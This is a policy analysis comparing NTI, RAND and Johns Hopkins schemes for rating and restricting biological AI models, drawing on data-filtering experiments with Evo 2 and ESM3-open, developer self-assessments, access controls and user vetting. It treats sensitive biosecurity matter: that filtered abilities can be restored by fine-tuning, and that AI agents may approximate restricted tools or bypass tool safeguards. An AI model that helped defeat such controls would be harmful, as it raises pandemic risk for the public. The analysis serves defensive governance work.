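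There is some reason for the stricter result, because a developer's purpose describes only one model, and other people can train different models on the same dataset. If data on how AAV avoids immunity also helped a model make predictions about dangerous viruses, the first developer's good intentions would be irrelevant. NTI says the model is unlikely to work for other viruses, which suggests that the data would not help much, but this is a judgement about a hypothetical model, not a test result.

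The proposed data board could address this with an exemption for viruses that can't spread on their own. A rule based only on viral families would be too coarse, because AAV belongs to the same family as parvovirus B19, which causes a common childhood rash.

The Johns Hopkins criteria for models would probably restrict the gene therapy team less than its data levels would. The team would need a review before development, and the reviewers would notice that the Center lists designing viruses to evade immunity as a concerning capability. But Pannu and colleagues give priority to transmissible threats, and a harmless virus that depends on another virus should not rank high. The team could pass the review and still have its new data fall under BDL-3 controls.

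RAND's assessors would probably place the model in the viral vector category. If it were public, its medium capability and easy availability might make it Amber, and a case-by-case assessment could take its purpose into account.

### What happens when developers leave viruses out

Whether the data levels are too lenient on Evo 2 depends on how closely a model's abilities follow its training data, which several groups have tested.

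Brixi and colleagues found that Evo 2 was bad at predicting the DNA of viruses that infect eukaryotes. They also compared its scores for mutated proteins with laboratory measurements of how well those proteins worked. The scores and measurements tended to rise and fall together for bacterial and human proteins, but they found no correlation for proteins from viruses that infect humans.

Evo 2's developers took its poor performance on viral proteins as a sign that excluding certain viruses from its training data had worked. But they had no version trained with those viruses to compare it with, so some of the poor performance might have come from viral proteins being hard to predict.

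EvolutionaryScale left a large set of viral proteins out of the training data for ESM3-open, the public version of ESM3. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that this substantially worsened the model's predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins and did little harm to its predictions for other proteins.

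Maiwald and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere, then ran the controlled comparison that Evo 2 lacked. They trained protein language models of the same design in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. They trained some on the full collection of proteins and others on versions that excluded viral proteins. The narrowest exclusion covered only viruses that infect humans, and the broadest covered all viruses and anything closely related to them. Every model had the same number of training steps, so differences between models of the same size should come mainly from the data.

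The team tested each model's predictions of the effects of mutations against 31 sets of measurements on viral proteins and 186 on other proteins. They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 when a model ranks the mutations exactly as the measurements do and 0 when its ranking is unrelated to them. The table shows how much this score rose between the smallest and largest models.

| Proteins in the test | Trained on everything | Trained without viral proteins |
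|---|---|---|
| Viral | +0.196 | +0.071 |
| Non-viral | +0.232 | +0.231 |

Leaving out the viruses barely affected the models' performance on other proteins. On viral proteins, the restricted models gained only about 36% as much from greater size as the unrestricted models did (uncertainty range 13% to 60%). The exclusion lowered the average viral score by 0.124 at 3 billion parameters and by 0.068 at 650 million. The team found no significant effect in the smaller models.

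The results support both sides of the argument about data. A model's training data clearly affected what it could predict about viruses, and the effect grew with the size of the model. But larger models were also better than smaller ones at predicting viral mutations when none had seen any viral proteins, presumably because they learned general rules about proteins that also apply to viruses. This explanation fits the finding that excluding viral proteins hurt predictions of a viral protein's stability less than predictions of how well a virus would function.

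One family of viruses also accounted for most of the average loss, and it was the only family for which Maiwald and colleagues could be confident that the largest model had got worse at predicting mutations. A developer therefore can't assume that an exclusion weakens a model equally for every virus.

The experiment provides less evidence about the data levels themselves. The team did not test the exclusion that matches BDL-1, which covers viruses that infect eukaryotes, at 3 billion parameters. Evo 2 is more than ten times larger than that, and it processes DNA instead of proteins. All the exclusions concerned sequences, so they can't show whether functional data belong in the higher levels. Maiwald and his colleague Oliver Crook also co-wrote the technical paper on data levels, although their results don't simply favour it.

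Maiwald and colleagues also found that fine-tuning could restore the lost ability.

Evo 2 did much better on a different kind of task. *ViroBench* (2026) tests genome models on tasks that include sorting viruses into biological groups and identifying what kind of host they infect. Models trained on a wide variety of viruses generally did best, but the 40-billion-parameter Evo 2 matched or beat some models built specifically for viral data. Another large model, AIDO.DNA, was also competitive, although its training set contained no viral sequences. One suggested explanation is that animal and plant genomes contain remnants of ancient viruses, so a model could still learn from some viral material after its developers had removed the viruses themselves.

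A second explanation is that viral sequences are unlike the cellular sequences a model was trained on. *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that ESM3-open's internal representations still separate viral proteins cleanly from cellular ones. That could help companies screen DNA orders, but identifying a protein as viral is much easier than predicting how a mutation will affect it.

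A model's training data therefore seem to be a reasonable guide to how well it makes detailed predictions about viruses, but a poor guide to how well it does broad classification. Most of the abilities that worry the Johns Hopkins researchers depend on detailed predictions, so it is defensible to treat Evo 2 more leniently than a model trained on human viruses. But BDL-0 describes only what went into a model, so its developer should test what the model can do before treating that label as permission to publish.

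Each of the three risk factors in NTI's guidance can raise a tool's level, but none explicitly allows a lower level for leaving out sensitive data. A developer could argue that excluding the data reduces the capabilities that could be misused, and the experiments suggest that this would often be right. NTI doesn't say how large a reduction would justify a lower level.

### Why there is no measured cut-off

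None of the three proposals includes a test score that moves a model from one tier to the next. The Index has numerical scores, but experts assign them mainly by reading about the tools.

Pannu and colleagues cite Anthropic's policy for chatbots as an example of a threshold set in advance. The threshold was a 25% increase in accuracy on advanced questions relevant to bioweapons, compared with using Google alone. Evaluators can't use this test on a model that only reads and writes DNA, because it can't answer written questions.

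Developers have numerical tests for biological models, such as the mutation tests that Maiwald and colleagues used, but nobody knows what the scores mean for safety. A drop of 0.124 in rank correlation shows that a model got worse at a task, but not whether it was useful to an attacker before the drop or still is afterwards. A cut-off at 0.3 or 0.5 would look precise but be no better founded than an expert's judgement.

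Harmless proxy tests would be safer than making a model's dangerous designs, but someone has to show that success on the proxy predicts success on the real task. Pannu and colleagues also expect different capabilities to improve together to some degree, but they don't know how closely. One test might replace several if the link is strong, but if it is weak, each capability needs its own test and cut-off.

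The right cut-off would also change over time. Pannu and colleagues say evaluators should consider what a model adds to the technology people already have. A model whose score was a large advance in 2024 might add nothing once several public models could match it. Evaluators would have to keep retesting public tools as well as testing new ones.

### An experiment that could supply one

The work by Maiwald and colleagues comes closest so far to the systematic tests that Bloomfield and colleagues want. A larger version could begin to connect the data levels to measured abilities.

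Researchers could train matched models on BDL-0 data alone, then add viral sequences to some and functional measurements to others. They would use harmless viruses in place of dangerous ones and repeat the comparison at several model sizes. If functional measurements produced a large improvement that sequences alone did not, that would strengthen the case for the higher data levels. If the largest models did just as well with sequences alone, Bloomfield and colleagues would need to reconsider how lightly they treat BDL-1.

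The same study could help with the other two models. It could show whether laboratory data about one harmless virus improve predictions about unrelated viruses. That result would help indicate whether BDL-3 is too strict for the gene therapy data. The study could also test NTI's assumption that a model with a wider range deserves more caution.

These comparisons would show which data matter, but setting a cut-off also requires knowing how a model's score relates to how much it helps a person. A second stage could give groups of scientists different versions of the model and the same harmless design task, with a control group using only existing tools. If success rose sharply above a certain score, that score would be a natural candidate for the cut-off, but a gradual rise would leave no obvious place to set one.

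Someone would still have to decide how much extra help is too much, preferably before seeing the results. That cut-off could also be unreliable, because a model's performance on a harmless stand-in virus may not predict what it can do with a dangerous one.

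## Who judges, and how much the developer's own assessment counts

No test score separates one tier from the next, so a tool's tier depends heavily on who judges it. NTI has the developer judge, while RAND uses outside analysts. Johns Hopkins would have scientists classify their own pathogen data and a committee then check the result, but its plans for judging models are less settled.

| | NTI | RAND and CLTR | Johns Hopkins: data | Johns Hopkins: models |
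|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges first | The developer, ideally with biosecurity experts | Outside analysts | The lead scientist | The developer, whose claims or plans can trigger a review |
| Who checks the judgement | Nobody, unless a funder or platform chooses to | Experts, in a deeper assessment of Red tools | A committee, or the Pathogen Data Board for the most worrying experiments | An independent evaluator, a review body or a funder, depending on the document |
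| Whether the result binds the developer or scientist | No | No | Yes, if Congress acts | Yes in the 2024 proposal, not at first in the 2026 one |
| How to appeal | No procedure | No procedure | To an independent body | No procedure |

### The case for each judge

The best reason to rely on developers is that they know the model. In its 2024 reply to the AI Safety Institute, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security accepted that developers best understand what their models can do, while biosecurity experts best understand pandemic threats. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders may be unsure of a model's capabilities when its training data are proprietary or state-controlled. Developers can also assess a model before anyone else has seen it, while every choice about release is still open.

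NTI's framework is voluntary, so it needs others to give developers a reason to use it. Funders could offer free computing, and one participant in NTI's project suggested that journals support managed access platforms for the tools they publish. Journals would have influence because academics need to publish. But Carter and Butchello report that most scientific journals currently require authors to make data and tools openly available.

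RAND's analysts have scored 57 tools, so they can tell whether an ability is unusual, which is hard for a team that has built only one. RAND also plans a calculator for developers, but does not intend it to certify safety. A developer could use a low score to help decide whether to release a tool, but not as proof that RAND had approved the release. The score's accuracy would also depend on the developer's answers.

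A neutral arbiter has no stake in a model's release, whereas publishing it can bring the developers citations, grants or customers, and they may persuade themselves that it is safe. In their technical paper on data levels, Bloomfield and colleagues want an arbiter who is neither hostile to scientists nor one of their funders.

Their Pathogen Data Board would consist of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. It would mostly write rules and leave individual cases to others. The lead scientist would classify data before collecting them, ideally with a simple tool from the board. An institutional or regional committee would then review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. The board would handle the most concerning types of experiment itself, and scientists could appeal decisions against them to an independent body. If Congress did not create the board quickly, the National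 Institutes of Health (NIH) could issue a first version of the rules.

This arrangement uses the scientist's knowledge without making the scientist's opinion final. It is the only proposal with a full procedure for disagreements, but that procedure covers data, not models.

### Who would judge a model under the Johns Hopkins proposals

In 2024 the Johns Hopkins researchers wanted a federal agency to be able to require an independent evaluation. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security added some details in its reply that December. Reviewers would first screen models on paper, using methods like CLTR's, to find the ones that needed testing. Those models would then go through a standard set of tests supplied by the government or a third party.

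The Center did not expect developers to create these tests on their own. Many have no reason to spend money on biosecurity and might fear the stigma of finding a dangerous capability in their own model. But the Center wanted developers to help design the tests, because they know what their models can do and which tests are practical.

The Center also doubted that the government could evaluate every model, so it proposed using outside companies, as the government already does in cybersecurity. Research grants could set aside money for the evaluation. The AI Safety Institute would publish guidance for evaluators, and developers could trust companies that followed it, although the institute would not check whether they did. The Center preferred a proper approval system if the institute had the power to run one.

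An evaluator whom the developer chooses and pays is not fully neutral. The Center hoped that competition among evaluators would lower prices and encourage better methods, but competition could also reward those who pass the most models. A funder could reduce that risk by assigning evaluators to developers.

For the stage before development, the Center proposed an Institutional Review Entity of biosecurity and AI experts. The developer would submit an assessment of risks and benefits with a plan for reducing the risks, and both the entity and the funding agency would examine it. The entity could require changes or refuse to approve the model.

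So one set of judges could assess a model before development and another before release. The reply does not say what happens if the two disagree, and it proposes no equivalent of the Pathogen Data Board to write rules for both.

### What NTI's six case studies found

In the case studies behind NTI's framework, Carter and Butchello describe how six unnamed organisations have made these decisions without an agreed procedure.

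| Organisation | What it controls | How it handled the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Small international organisation | A tool and data for testing the screening of DNA orders | Identified the risks itself and wants guidance on matching them to access |
| Small foundation | Datasets for training biological AI | Removes sequences that match known pathogens or toxins |
| US national laboratory working on biodefence | Data, design tools and linked experiments | Consulted biosecurity experts ad hoc |
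| International vaccine collaboration | Virus databases and models | Worked with its partners, without a systematic method |
| Funder and developer of biological models | Databases and models for health research | Carried out detailed evaluations with biosecurity experts |
| US national laboratory modelling epidemics | A detailed model of outbreaks in the United States | Followed its government sponsor's instruction to restrict access |

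Carter and Butchello conclude that the organisations had little guidance and made many of their decisions about risk ad hoc. Even after consulting biosecurity specialists, the biodefence laboratory had no established method and the funder was unsure which restrictions suited which level of risk.

The epidemic modellers had the easiest decision because their sponsor made it for them, and they said it would have been much harder otherwise. But only federal agencies needed their results, so the sponsor did not have to weigh the needs of thousands of outside scientists. Even this simple restriction made the modellers' work difficult to publish.

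The organisations also restricted access for reasons unrelated to biosecurity. The foundation did so mainly to let the scientists who supplied its data publish first. Others had to consider licences or negotiate with journals over what to release. Outsiders therefore can't assume that the developer of a restricted model judged it dangerous.

Six interviews can't show how often developers misjudge risk, and Carter and Butchello did not re-rate the tools to check. The case studies also leave out developers who have never considered restricting access, and those developers probably have even less of a method for judging risk.

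### How the developers of AlphaFold 3 judged it

*Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024) is Google DeepMind's own account of its assessment. A team responsible for ethics and safety worked with the AlphaFold scientists and outside experts to assess the likelihood and impact of possible harms and benefits. An internal council then reviewed the assessment. Over the whole AlphaFold project, the company consulted more than 50 experts in fields from virology to national security.

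The assessors compared AlphaFold 3 with what people could already use, including other structure predictors and the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that includes viral protein structures. They concluded that the model was safe to release because it did not materially increase risk compared with similar tools.

When Google DeepMind launched the free server, it blocked a small number of viral protein sequences. Griffin and colleagues describe the block as a screening experiment that could help with more powerful models later. They wrote this before the company gave academics the weights, which carry a different kind of risk.

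This was a serious process, but outsiders can't check much of it. Griffin and colleagues do not name the experts or report whether any of them objected. Their comparison with existing tools could also miss a gradual rise in risk, whichever developer used it. If each new model is only slightly more capable than the last, every developer can truthfully report no material increase in risk while the field as a whole becomes much more dangerous. Analysts who follow many tools over several years are more likely to notice the cumulative increase.

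Google DeepMind still makes the final decision about its own models. In July 2026 Helen King, its vice president of responsibility, said the company would not launch a model that was reaching a "critical capability level" without suitable safeguards. She added that this had not happened yet, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind launched an AI biosecurity programme to fight biological threats*. Her wording suggests that the company would decide for itself whether a model had reached that level.

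### How the developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 judged them

EvolutionaryScale's main safeguard for ESM3-open was to filter its training data. The company removed viral proteins, other proteins connected to a US list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and 9,462 keywords associated with viruses and toxins, about 14% of all keywords. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security reports that the company measured the filter's effect by comparing versions of the model trained with and without the worrying sequences.

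In its 2024 comments to a US standards agency, *NIST AI 800-1, Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security points out that EvolutionaryScale's paper on ESM3 does not mention filtering the data for ESM3 models other than ESM3-open. The largest of these has 98 billion parameters. EvolutionaryScale's test was good evidence that the filter worked on ESM3-open as published, but it did not show what the model could do after fine-tuning.

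The Evo team brought in Tina Hernandez-Boussard, Madelena Ng and Ashley Lewis of Stanford to investigate the first model's ethics and safety and recommend precautions, according to Arc Institute's *Evo*. Hernandez-Boussard and members of her laboratory also helped with Evo 2. The Arc Institute says that Evo 2's developers left certain pathogens out of the training data and made sure the model "would not return productive answers" to queries about them. They then released Evo 2 in full, even though the first Evo had earlier been fine-tuned.

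Hernandez-Boussard, Ng and Lewis also co-wrote Bloomfield and colleagues' 2024 *Science* article, which argued that voluntary risk assessment "will not be sufficient". The three had seen a conscientious voluntary assessment from the inside and still wanted mandatory rules. Hernandez-Boussard and Ng are among Evo 2's authors, so the group was not entirely independent of the models.

Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins told The New York Times (2026) that the decision to exclude viruses was "quite commendable" because developers "don't get any guidance from anywhere."

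Smaller teams have assessed their own models too. One team considered the biosecurity risk of *Protein Set Transformer*, its model trained on viral proteins, low partly because only 0.2% of the viruses in the training data infect humans. *Extending protein language models to a viral genomic scale using biologically induced sparse attention* describes models whose training data include human pathogens, but rates them as less risky than Evo because they produce numerical summaries of sequences for later analysis and are not designed to write new sequences.

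Each argument is plausible, but the teams used different standards. Google DeepMind compared its model with existing tools, EvolutionaryScale measured the effect of a filter, and the two smaller teams pointed to the make-up of the data or the type of output. Nobody could use these assessments to rank the models by risk. A shared set of questions would help even if developers continued to assess their own models.

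### What Johns Hopkins learned from earlier oversight

For decades, American scientists have worked under rules for risky research, and Bloomfield and colleagues draw four lessons from that experience for their data proposal.

First, vague standards lead to inconsistent decisions. Under US policy on dual-use research (work that could help or harm), scientists have had to judge whether they can "reasonably anticipate" that an experiment will make a pathogen more infectious. Committees that protect human research subjects regularly have to weigh the risks and benefits of studies far outside their members' expertise. Bloomfield and colleagues want rules specific enough that two committees would treat the same dataset alike.

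Their second lesson is about self-regulation. NIH is the world's largest funder of basic research and has also administered many of the rules meant to keep research safe. It leaves much of this oversight to committees at the institutions it funds. This protects scientists from political interference, but Bloomfield and colleagues worry that it gives too much authority to people who can't be objective.

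Third, slow decisions do damage, especially when nobody can challenge them. NIH's committees on human genetic data are slow, and scientists have complained that some of their refusals seem arbitrary or aimed at unpopular lines of research. Appealing a refusal is difficult or impossible. The data proposal therefore includes deadlines and an independent appeal.

Many of the rules apply only to people who take government money. NIH's biosafety guidelines apply only to institutions with NIH grants, and the policy on dual-use research has a similar limit. A private company may be free to do the same work, restrained only by a voluntary commitment. Bloomfield and colleagues would apply the data rules to everyone.

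Their own draft does not yet follow the first lesson. They criticise the phrase "reasonably anticipated", but BDL-1 to BDL-4 each begin with data "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system something. They expect the board to write more precise definitions. Until it does, a committee would face the same kind of question that earlier committees have struggled with.

The proposal also keeps some self-regulation. The lead scientist makes the first decision, and the committee that reviews it may belong to the same university. The board's rules and the independent appeal are meant to limit the bias this could cause. But a scientist would have no reason to appeal a classification that was too lenient, so outside checks on a sample of approvals would also be useful.

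### Do the lessons apply to models?

Vague standards are also a problem for models, where they are harder to avoid. A committee can apply a written rule to a planned experiment because the scientist knows which virus and measurements it will involve, but a model's capabilities may be unclear until someone trains and tests it. The 2026 Johns Hopkins criteria depend partly on whether developers can "reasonably expect" a capability of concern, which is close to the wording that Bloomfield and colleagues criticise. The part of those criteria that depends on training data is clearer, so a rule for models could start there.

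Self-regulation is probably a bigger problem for models than for data. If a university committee wrongly approves access to a dataset on a secure system, the host can still withdraw that access, but nobody can withdraw a model's weights after their release. The university may also share in the publicity for the release. These problems weigh against the Center's December 2024 plan to let funding agencies help decide whether a model goes ahead, because funders also have an interest in the success of the projects they support. The later data paper's insistence on a neutral arbiter is more convincing.

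But a neutral judge may be hard to find. Few people understand both pathogens and biological AI, and several of them help build the models or write the proposals. People with no stake in a release can have other biases. Critics would blame a reviewer who approved a model that later caused harm, but hardly anyone would notice if the reviewer blocked a useful one. A review body should therefore publish how many models it restricts, along with general reasons that do not reveal anything dangerous.

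In its 2024 reply, the Center noted that earlier US reviews of research on enhanced pandemic pathogens drew criticism because the public could not see how they worked or who took part. The Center would therefore publish some information about model evaluations and let selected outside experts see the rest under secure conditions. That is a reasonable compromise, since the full details could help people evade the tests.

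Deadlines and appeals carry over easily from datasets to models, but someone has to decide what happens when a reviewer misses a deadline. Automatic approval is tolerable for a dataset whose users work through a controlled system, but for open weights it would allow an irreversible release just because the review was late. A better default for models would be to allow API access until the review is finished.

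The case for covering everyone is at least as strong for models, because both companies and universities build them. The Center made this point when it proposed extending the review of federally funded research to private developers. A rule that covered only grant holders would leave out companies such as EvolutionaryScale and Google DeepMind whenever they used their own money.

### A developer chooses level 2 and an assessor says Red

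Suppose a university group builds a general protein model. Nobody has made any of its designs in a laboratory, so the group assigns it to level 2 because it resembles NTI's example for that level. Several hundred people register and download the weights. An outside assessor then applies the Global Risk Index's questions and rates the model Red, because it seems unusually good at predicting how mutations affect dangerous viruses and is easy to obtain.

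The two ratings don't necessarily conflict, because a Red rating takes availability into account and an NTI level does not. The group and the assessor should first compare their views of the model's capabilities alone. In this case they disagree on those too, since the group thinks the ability is minor and the assessor thinks it is serious.

In NTI's framework, Carter and Butchello give outside experts no power to overrule the group's decision. The group can keep registering new users and can let existing ones share the model with other legitimate users. A funder or hosting platform could insist on level 3 checks as a condition of its support, but NTI does not require either to do so.

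RAND's approach calls for a deeper assessment but does not require the developers to stop the downloads. The developers may not know about the rating, because the Index does not disclose which tools it assessed. Under the planned observatory, an official could learn of the concern while the developers continued to distribute the weights.

The Johns Hopkins answer depends on which document applies. Under the 2024 *Science* proposal, a federal agency could have required an independent evaluation before the first download. The review proposed in June 2026 would have come earlier, before the group built the model, but at first it would be voluntary. If the group had used newly created pathogen data, a committee would have classified the data, and the scientist who produced them could have appealed. Neither the committee's decision nor the appeal would determine whether the finished model belonged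 at level 2.

None of the three organizations explains how to resolve a conflict between its scheme and another. NTI does not say that a Red rating should raise a tool's level, and RAND does not say that a developer's level 2 assessment should count against a Red rating. Johns Hopkins does not make its evaluators the final authority over either. A funder that wanted its grant holders to follow all three schemes would have to write its own rule for resolving conflicts.

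One workable rule would be to pause new downloads and offer the model through an API with identity checks while an independent evaluator tested the disputed ability. The assessor would have to explain the Red rating to the group in confidence, and the pause would end after a fixed period unless the evaluator found a problem. This would inconvenience, for a few months, researchers who needed the weights, but it would keep the number of uncontrolled copies from growing.

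Even if the evaluator confirmed that the model was good at predicting the mutations, the two sides might still disagree about whether that made it dangerous. Someone other than the developer or the original assessor would then have to decide.

### Testing the judges

The argument over who should judge rests largely on untested claims. Developers may know their models best, but that doesn't show that they rate risk accurately. Outside experts, who may be more objective, could be relying on misleading papers. A blind comparison of the two groups' ratings would provide better evidence than further argument about incentives.

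Researchers could choose about 40 tools of different kinds and ask each tool's developers to assign an NTI level. Two separate panels of biosecurity experts would rate the same tools with the same guidance. No one would see anyone else's ratings until the end. The researchers would then run harmless proxy tests on the tools the raters disagreed about most to see whose description of the capabilities was more accurate.

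Whether the two panels agree with each other matters as much as whether they agree with the developers. If the panels often disagreed with each other, the problem would lie in the guidance, and transferring authority from developers to experts would achieve little. The case for outside review would be much stronger if the panels agreed closely but developers consistently gave lower ratings.

Developers could give their own tools low risk ratings out of self-interest or because they lack biosecurity knowledge. To find out which, the researchers could also ask them to rate similar tools built by other people. If developers agreed with the experts about those tools but rated their own lower than the experts did, their ratings would need an independent check. If they underrated everyone's tools, they might only need better guidance, which would support NTI's approach.

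The study would have to recruit ordinary academic developers as well as the careful ones who volunteer for biosecurity projects. It should also tell some participants that a funder will use their ratings to set access rules. People may rate their own work as less risky when a high risk level would stop them from publishing it.

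## Whether access restrictions would hold, and the gaps that remain

Even if everyone agreed on a tool's risk level, the rating would reduce misuse only if someone restricted access to the tool and the restriction lasted. So far, very few developers of biological design tools have restricted access to them.

### How rare safeguards are

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* takes its figure of 3% of tools with safeguards from a 2025 Epoch AI post, *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*. In the post, Villalobos and Atanasov report that "fewer than 3%" of the "over 360 models" in their dataset have safeguards, which they count as data filtering, risk evaluations, refusals and access controls. Their sample was not random, because they favoured recent models at the frontier of capability, size or scientific impact. The most capable models tended to have more safeguards.

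A newer and larger survey, Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. It found documented safeguards for 3.2% of them, but over half of those were frontier chatbots. Without the chatbots, the share was 1.4%, or about 17 models. Roughly a third of these used training-data filtering, which fine-tuning can undo if the weights are public.

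Epoch AI used a language model to extract details from published papers for its survey, then checked by hand every entry that reported a safeguard. The survey could have missed safeguards not mentioned in the papers, such as a company's private checks on its customers.

A low overall share is not alarming in itself, because all three proposals would leave many tools unrestricted. It matters more that the riskier tools don't seem to be harder to get. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports no correlation between misuse-relevant capabilities and accessibility among the 57 tools assessed in the Global Risk Index.

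### Tools and data that are already public

Restricting a new tool achieves less when people can download a similar one. Of the 57 tools, 82.5% had at least one open component, and most of the Red tools were fully open.

If a laboratory builds a model that predicts a viral trait slightly better than a free model does, restricting the new model would deny an attacker only that improvement, while every legitimate user would have to apply for access. The same restriction would achieve far more if the free model were much worse. The developer therefore needs to know how much better the new model is than the best public one.

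NTI and Johns Hopkins both consider what a model adds to existing technology, but neither says whether to lower a model's tier when a rival model is publicly available. Always lowering the tier in that case would let risk rise gradually from one release to the next.

NTI's access table helps developers decide how to release a new tool, but offers little to those who have already published a level 3 model. RAND comes closest to dealing with existing tools, because it searches for them for its Index and gives priority to those that are easy to obtain. But RAND has no method for recalling an open tool if a deeper assessment confirms that it is dangerous.

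The Johns Hopkins data levels would restrict only new data. Epoch AI found that 38 of the 1,009 models with known training data were trained on sequences from GISAID, the virus database. Those sequences would stay as accessible as they are now. The review that Hanke and colleagues proposed would also cover existing data, but developers could ignore it as long as it remained voluntary.

The proposals lack a plan for dangerous tools that anyone can already download. Hosting sites could partly address this by requiring registration for further downloads. Carter and Butchello note that Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing AI models, already lets developers require registration and a licence agreement. Registration would not affect existing copies, but it would make new ones slightly harder to get. The existing copies would also matter less over time if developers restricted the more capable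 tools that replaced them.

### Models that other people fine-tune or pass on

In the newer Epoch AI survey, 253 models, or about one in five, were built from another developer's model. The most common starting point was ESM-2, a family of protein language models, which 58 of them used. The survey counts only models described in papers, so it leaves out unpublished fine-tuned versions of ESM-2.

The proposals make different people responsible for models derived from existing ones. Under NTI's framework, a person who fine-tunes a model would presumably count as its new developer and choose its risk level. Carter and Butchello don't explain whether the new model would start at the original's level. RAND's analysts would assess the new model as a separate tool if they noticed it.

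The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security comes closest to closing this gap. Its 2024 advice makes the original developer responsible for models that someone could readily make dangerous, while that developer still controls them. The difficulty is how strictly to read "readily". Anyone with the weights can fine-tune a general protein model, so a strict reading would stop developers from publishing most of the models that other scientists build on. A looser reading would require a standard test of how much data, money and skill the modification took, and the Center has not set one.

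A licence lets honest users know what they may do, and it gives the developer grounds to cut off a known user who breaks the terms. Universities and companies have lawyers and reputations, so they have reasons to comply. But a licence can't retrieve a leaked copy or identify who leaked it, and it is unlikely to deter someone who is already planning a serious crime.

NTI's licence terms also leave a gap even when users comply. Suppose one group shares a level 2 protein model with registered users, and a second group fine-tunes it on measurements from a dangerous virus. The licence would let the second group pass the model to other identifiable, legitimate users. But the fine-tuned version might belong at level 4, where NTI would forbid further sharing. The original licence would not impose that restriction unless its drafters had anticipated this kind of fine-tuning.

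A standard licence clause could fix that by requiring anyone who fine-tunes a model to reassess it before sharing it, and to apply the terms for the original or the new risk level, whichever is higher. Some open-source software licences similarly require anyone who distributes a modified program to keep the original terms. The clause would fit naturally in the licence templates that NTI wants.

### AI agents and combinations of tools

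The three proposals mainly rate one tool or one dataset at a time. In its July 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum argues that an AI agent combined with biological tools may have abilities that testers would miss if they examined each part alone. An agent could help experts do things that were previously impractical and make existing tools easier for novices to use.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief also describes a more direct threat to access restrictions. AI agents may increasingly be able to approximate a restricted tool from published papers and open software, or help users restore abilities that developers had filtered out. If so, withholding a model's weights would delay access to its abilities less than it does now. The Forum calls these concerns preliminary and bases them largely on conversations with experts, so the brief does not establish how often such attempts would succeed.

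Johns Hopkins comes closest to covering combinations of tools, because its researchers want evaluators to consider them. It has no practical method for this yet, and testing every combination would be impossible. The 57 tools in the Index alone form 1,596 pairs, even without agents. Evaluators would have to choose the few sequences of tasks that worried them most, test those from start to finish with harmless substitutes, and repeat the tests when much better agents appeared. A tool could then need a stricter tier even if its developers hadn't changed it.

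In *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*, RAND researchers Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that safeguards built into biological tools to keep AI agents out were ineffective against today's agents.

The Frontier Model Forum wants safeguards that work together across the AI model, the software that runs the agent, the biological tools and the systems that host them. For riskier work, these could include extra authorisation, activity logs and human review. The company that runs an agent is well placed to help because it may see a whole series of steps, while the host of a biological tool sees only the queries sent to that tool.

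NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) reports that company policies are slowing public access to agents that use biological tools. In August 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic withheld protein design and other research biology abilities from general access in its most capable model. These limits don't apply to people who run an openly released agent on their own computers. The Forum, whose members are AI companies, also says its members can't monitor the wider collection of biological tools.

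NTI could make a small change to its proposal and require a person to register each account that uses a level 2 tool through an API. Agents could still use the tool, but the host would have somebody to contact if one behaved suspiciously.

### Checking users in layers

A host can also make misuse harder by checking users in several ways instead of relying on a single decision at the start. *Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes such a system, based on the rules banks follow to prevent money laundering. A researcher applies through their institution, which confirms who they are and vouches for the planned use. The host then screens the model's outputs for similarity to known pathogens or hazardous functions, and watches for patterns of use that don't fit the researcher's stated purpose.

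For example, a researcher designing flu vaccines might generate sequences that resemble viral proteins. The system would flag them, and a human reviewer would let the work continue because they matched the researcher's stated purpose. The same sequences from someone who claimed to be studying mitochondrial genomes would prompt a closer review.

NTI's framework and the Johns Hopkins data levels also combine several checks, but they rely on different people and controls.

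| | NTI | Feldman and colleagues | Johns Hopkins (data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who vets the user | The developer or a shared platform | The user's institution, if the host trusts it | The data provider or another body, with stricter checks at higher levels |
| Control during use | Monitoring and screening, for API users | Output screening and monitoring of behaviour over time | Activity logs, then a secure computing environment at BDL-3 and BDL-4 |
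| Response to a concern | Question the user or refuse the request | Human review, then possible loss of access on several platforms | Block unsafe results from leaving the secure environment |

Asking institutions to vouch for their staff would save small developers work. It would also give each institution something to lose, since a host could stop trusting all of that institution's researchers. But it would worsen the equity problem in NTI's checks. Feldman and colleagues suggest that hosts look for signs such as a biosafety committee or a record of compliance, which a new institute may lack. They would let an established institution sponsor an outsider, but the outsider would have to find one willing to take responsibility.

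The most useful addition from Feldman and colleagues is a shared list of people and institutions that have lost access for misuse. Without it, someone who loses access at one host can apply to another. But they leave appeals to each host, and a mistaken entry could shut a scientist out of many tools at once, so the list would also need a shared process for correcting errors.

Their system could start without new laws, but it works only for tools that stay on a host's computers. They acknowledge that open models bypass it, that a well-resourced state could set up a front institution, and that a patient insider would be hard to catch. The Johns Hopkins secure environments offer the strongest control over what leaves the system, but they cost the most. For most level 3 and 4 tools, NTI's checks combined with institutional vouching and a shared exclusion list would probably be more realistic.

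### Who would pay, and who would get credit

Managed access needs funding for as long as a tool is available, because someone has to run the API, vet new users and investigate suspicious activity. The grant that paid for building the model may last only three years. In NTI's case studies, small organisations worried about these continuing costs, while the American national laboratories were confident that they already had the computers, lawyers and staff. Without outside money, small organisations would find managed access harder to provide than better-resourced institutions would.

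Carter and Butchello want funders to supply the computing and to pay for new shared platforms where none exist. Their proposal deals with developers' costs more directly than any other. Johns Hopkins wants public money for pathogen data, and RAND's ratings cost developers nothing because they impose no restrictions.

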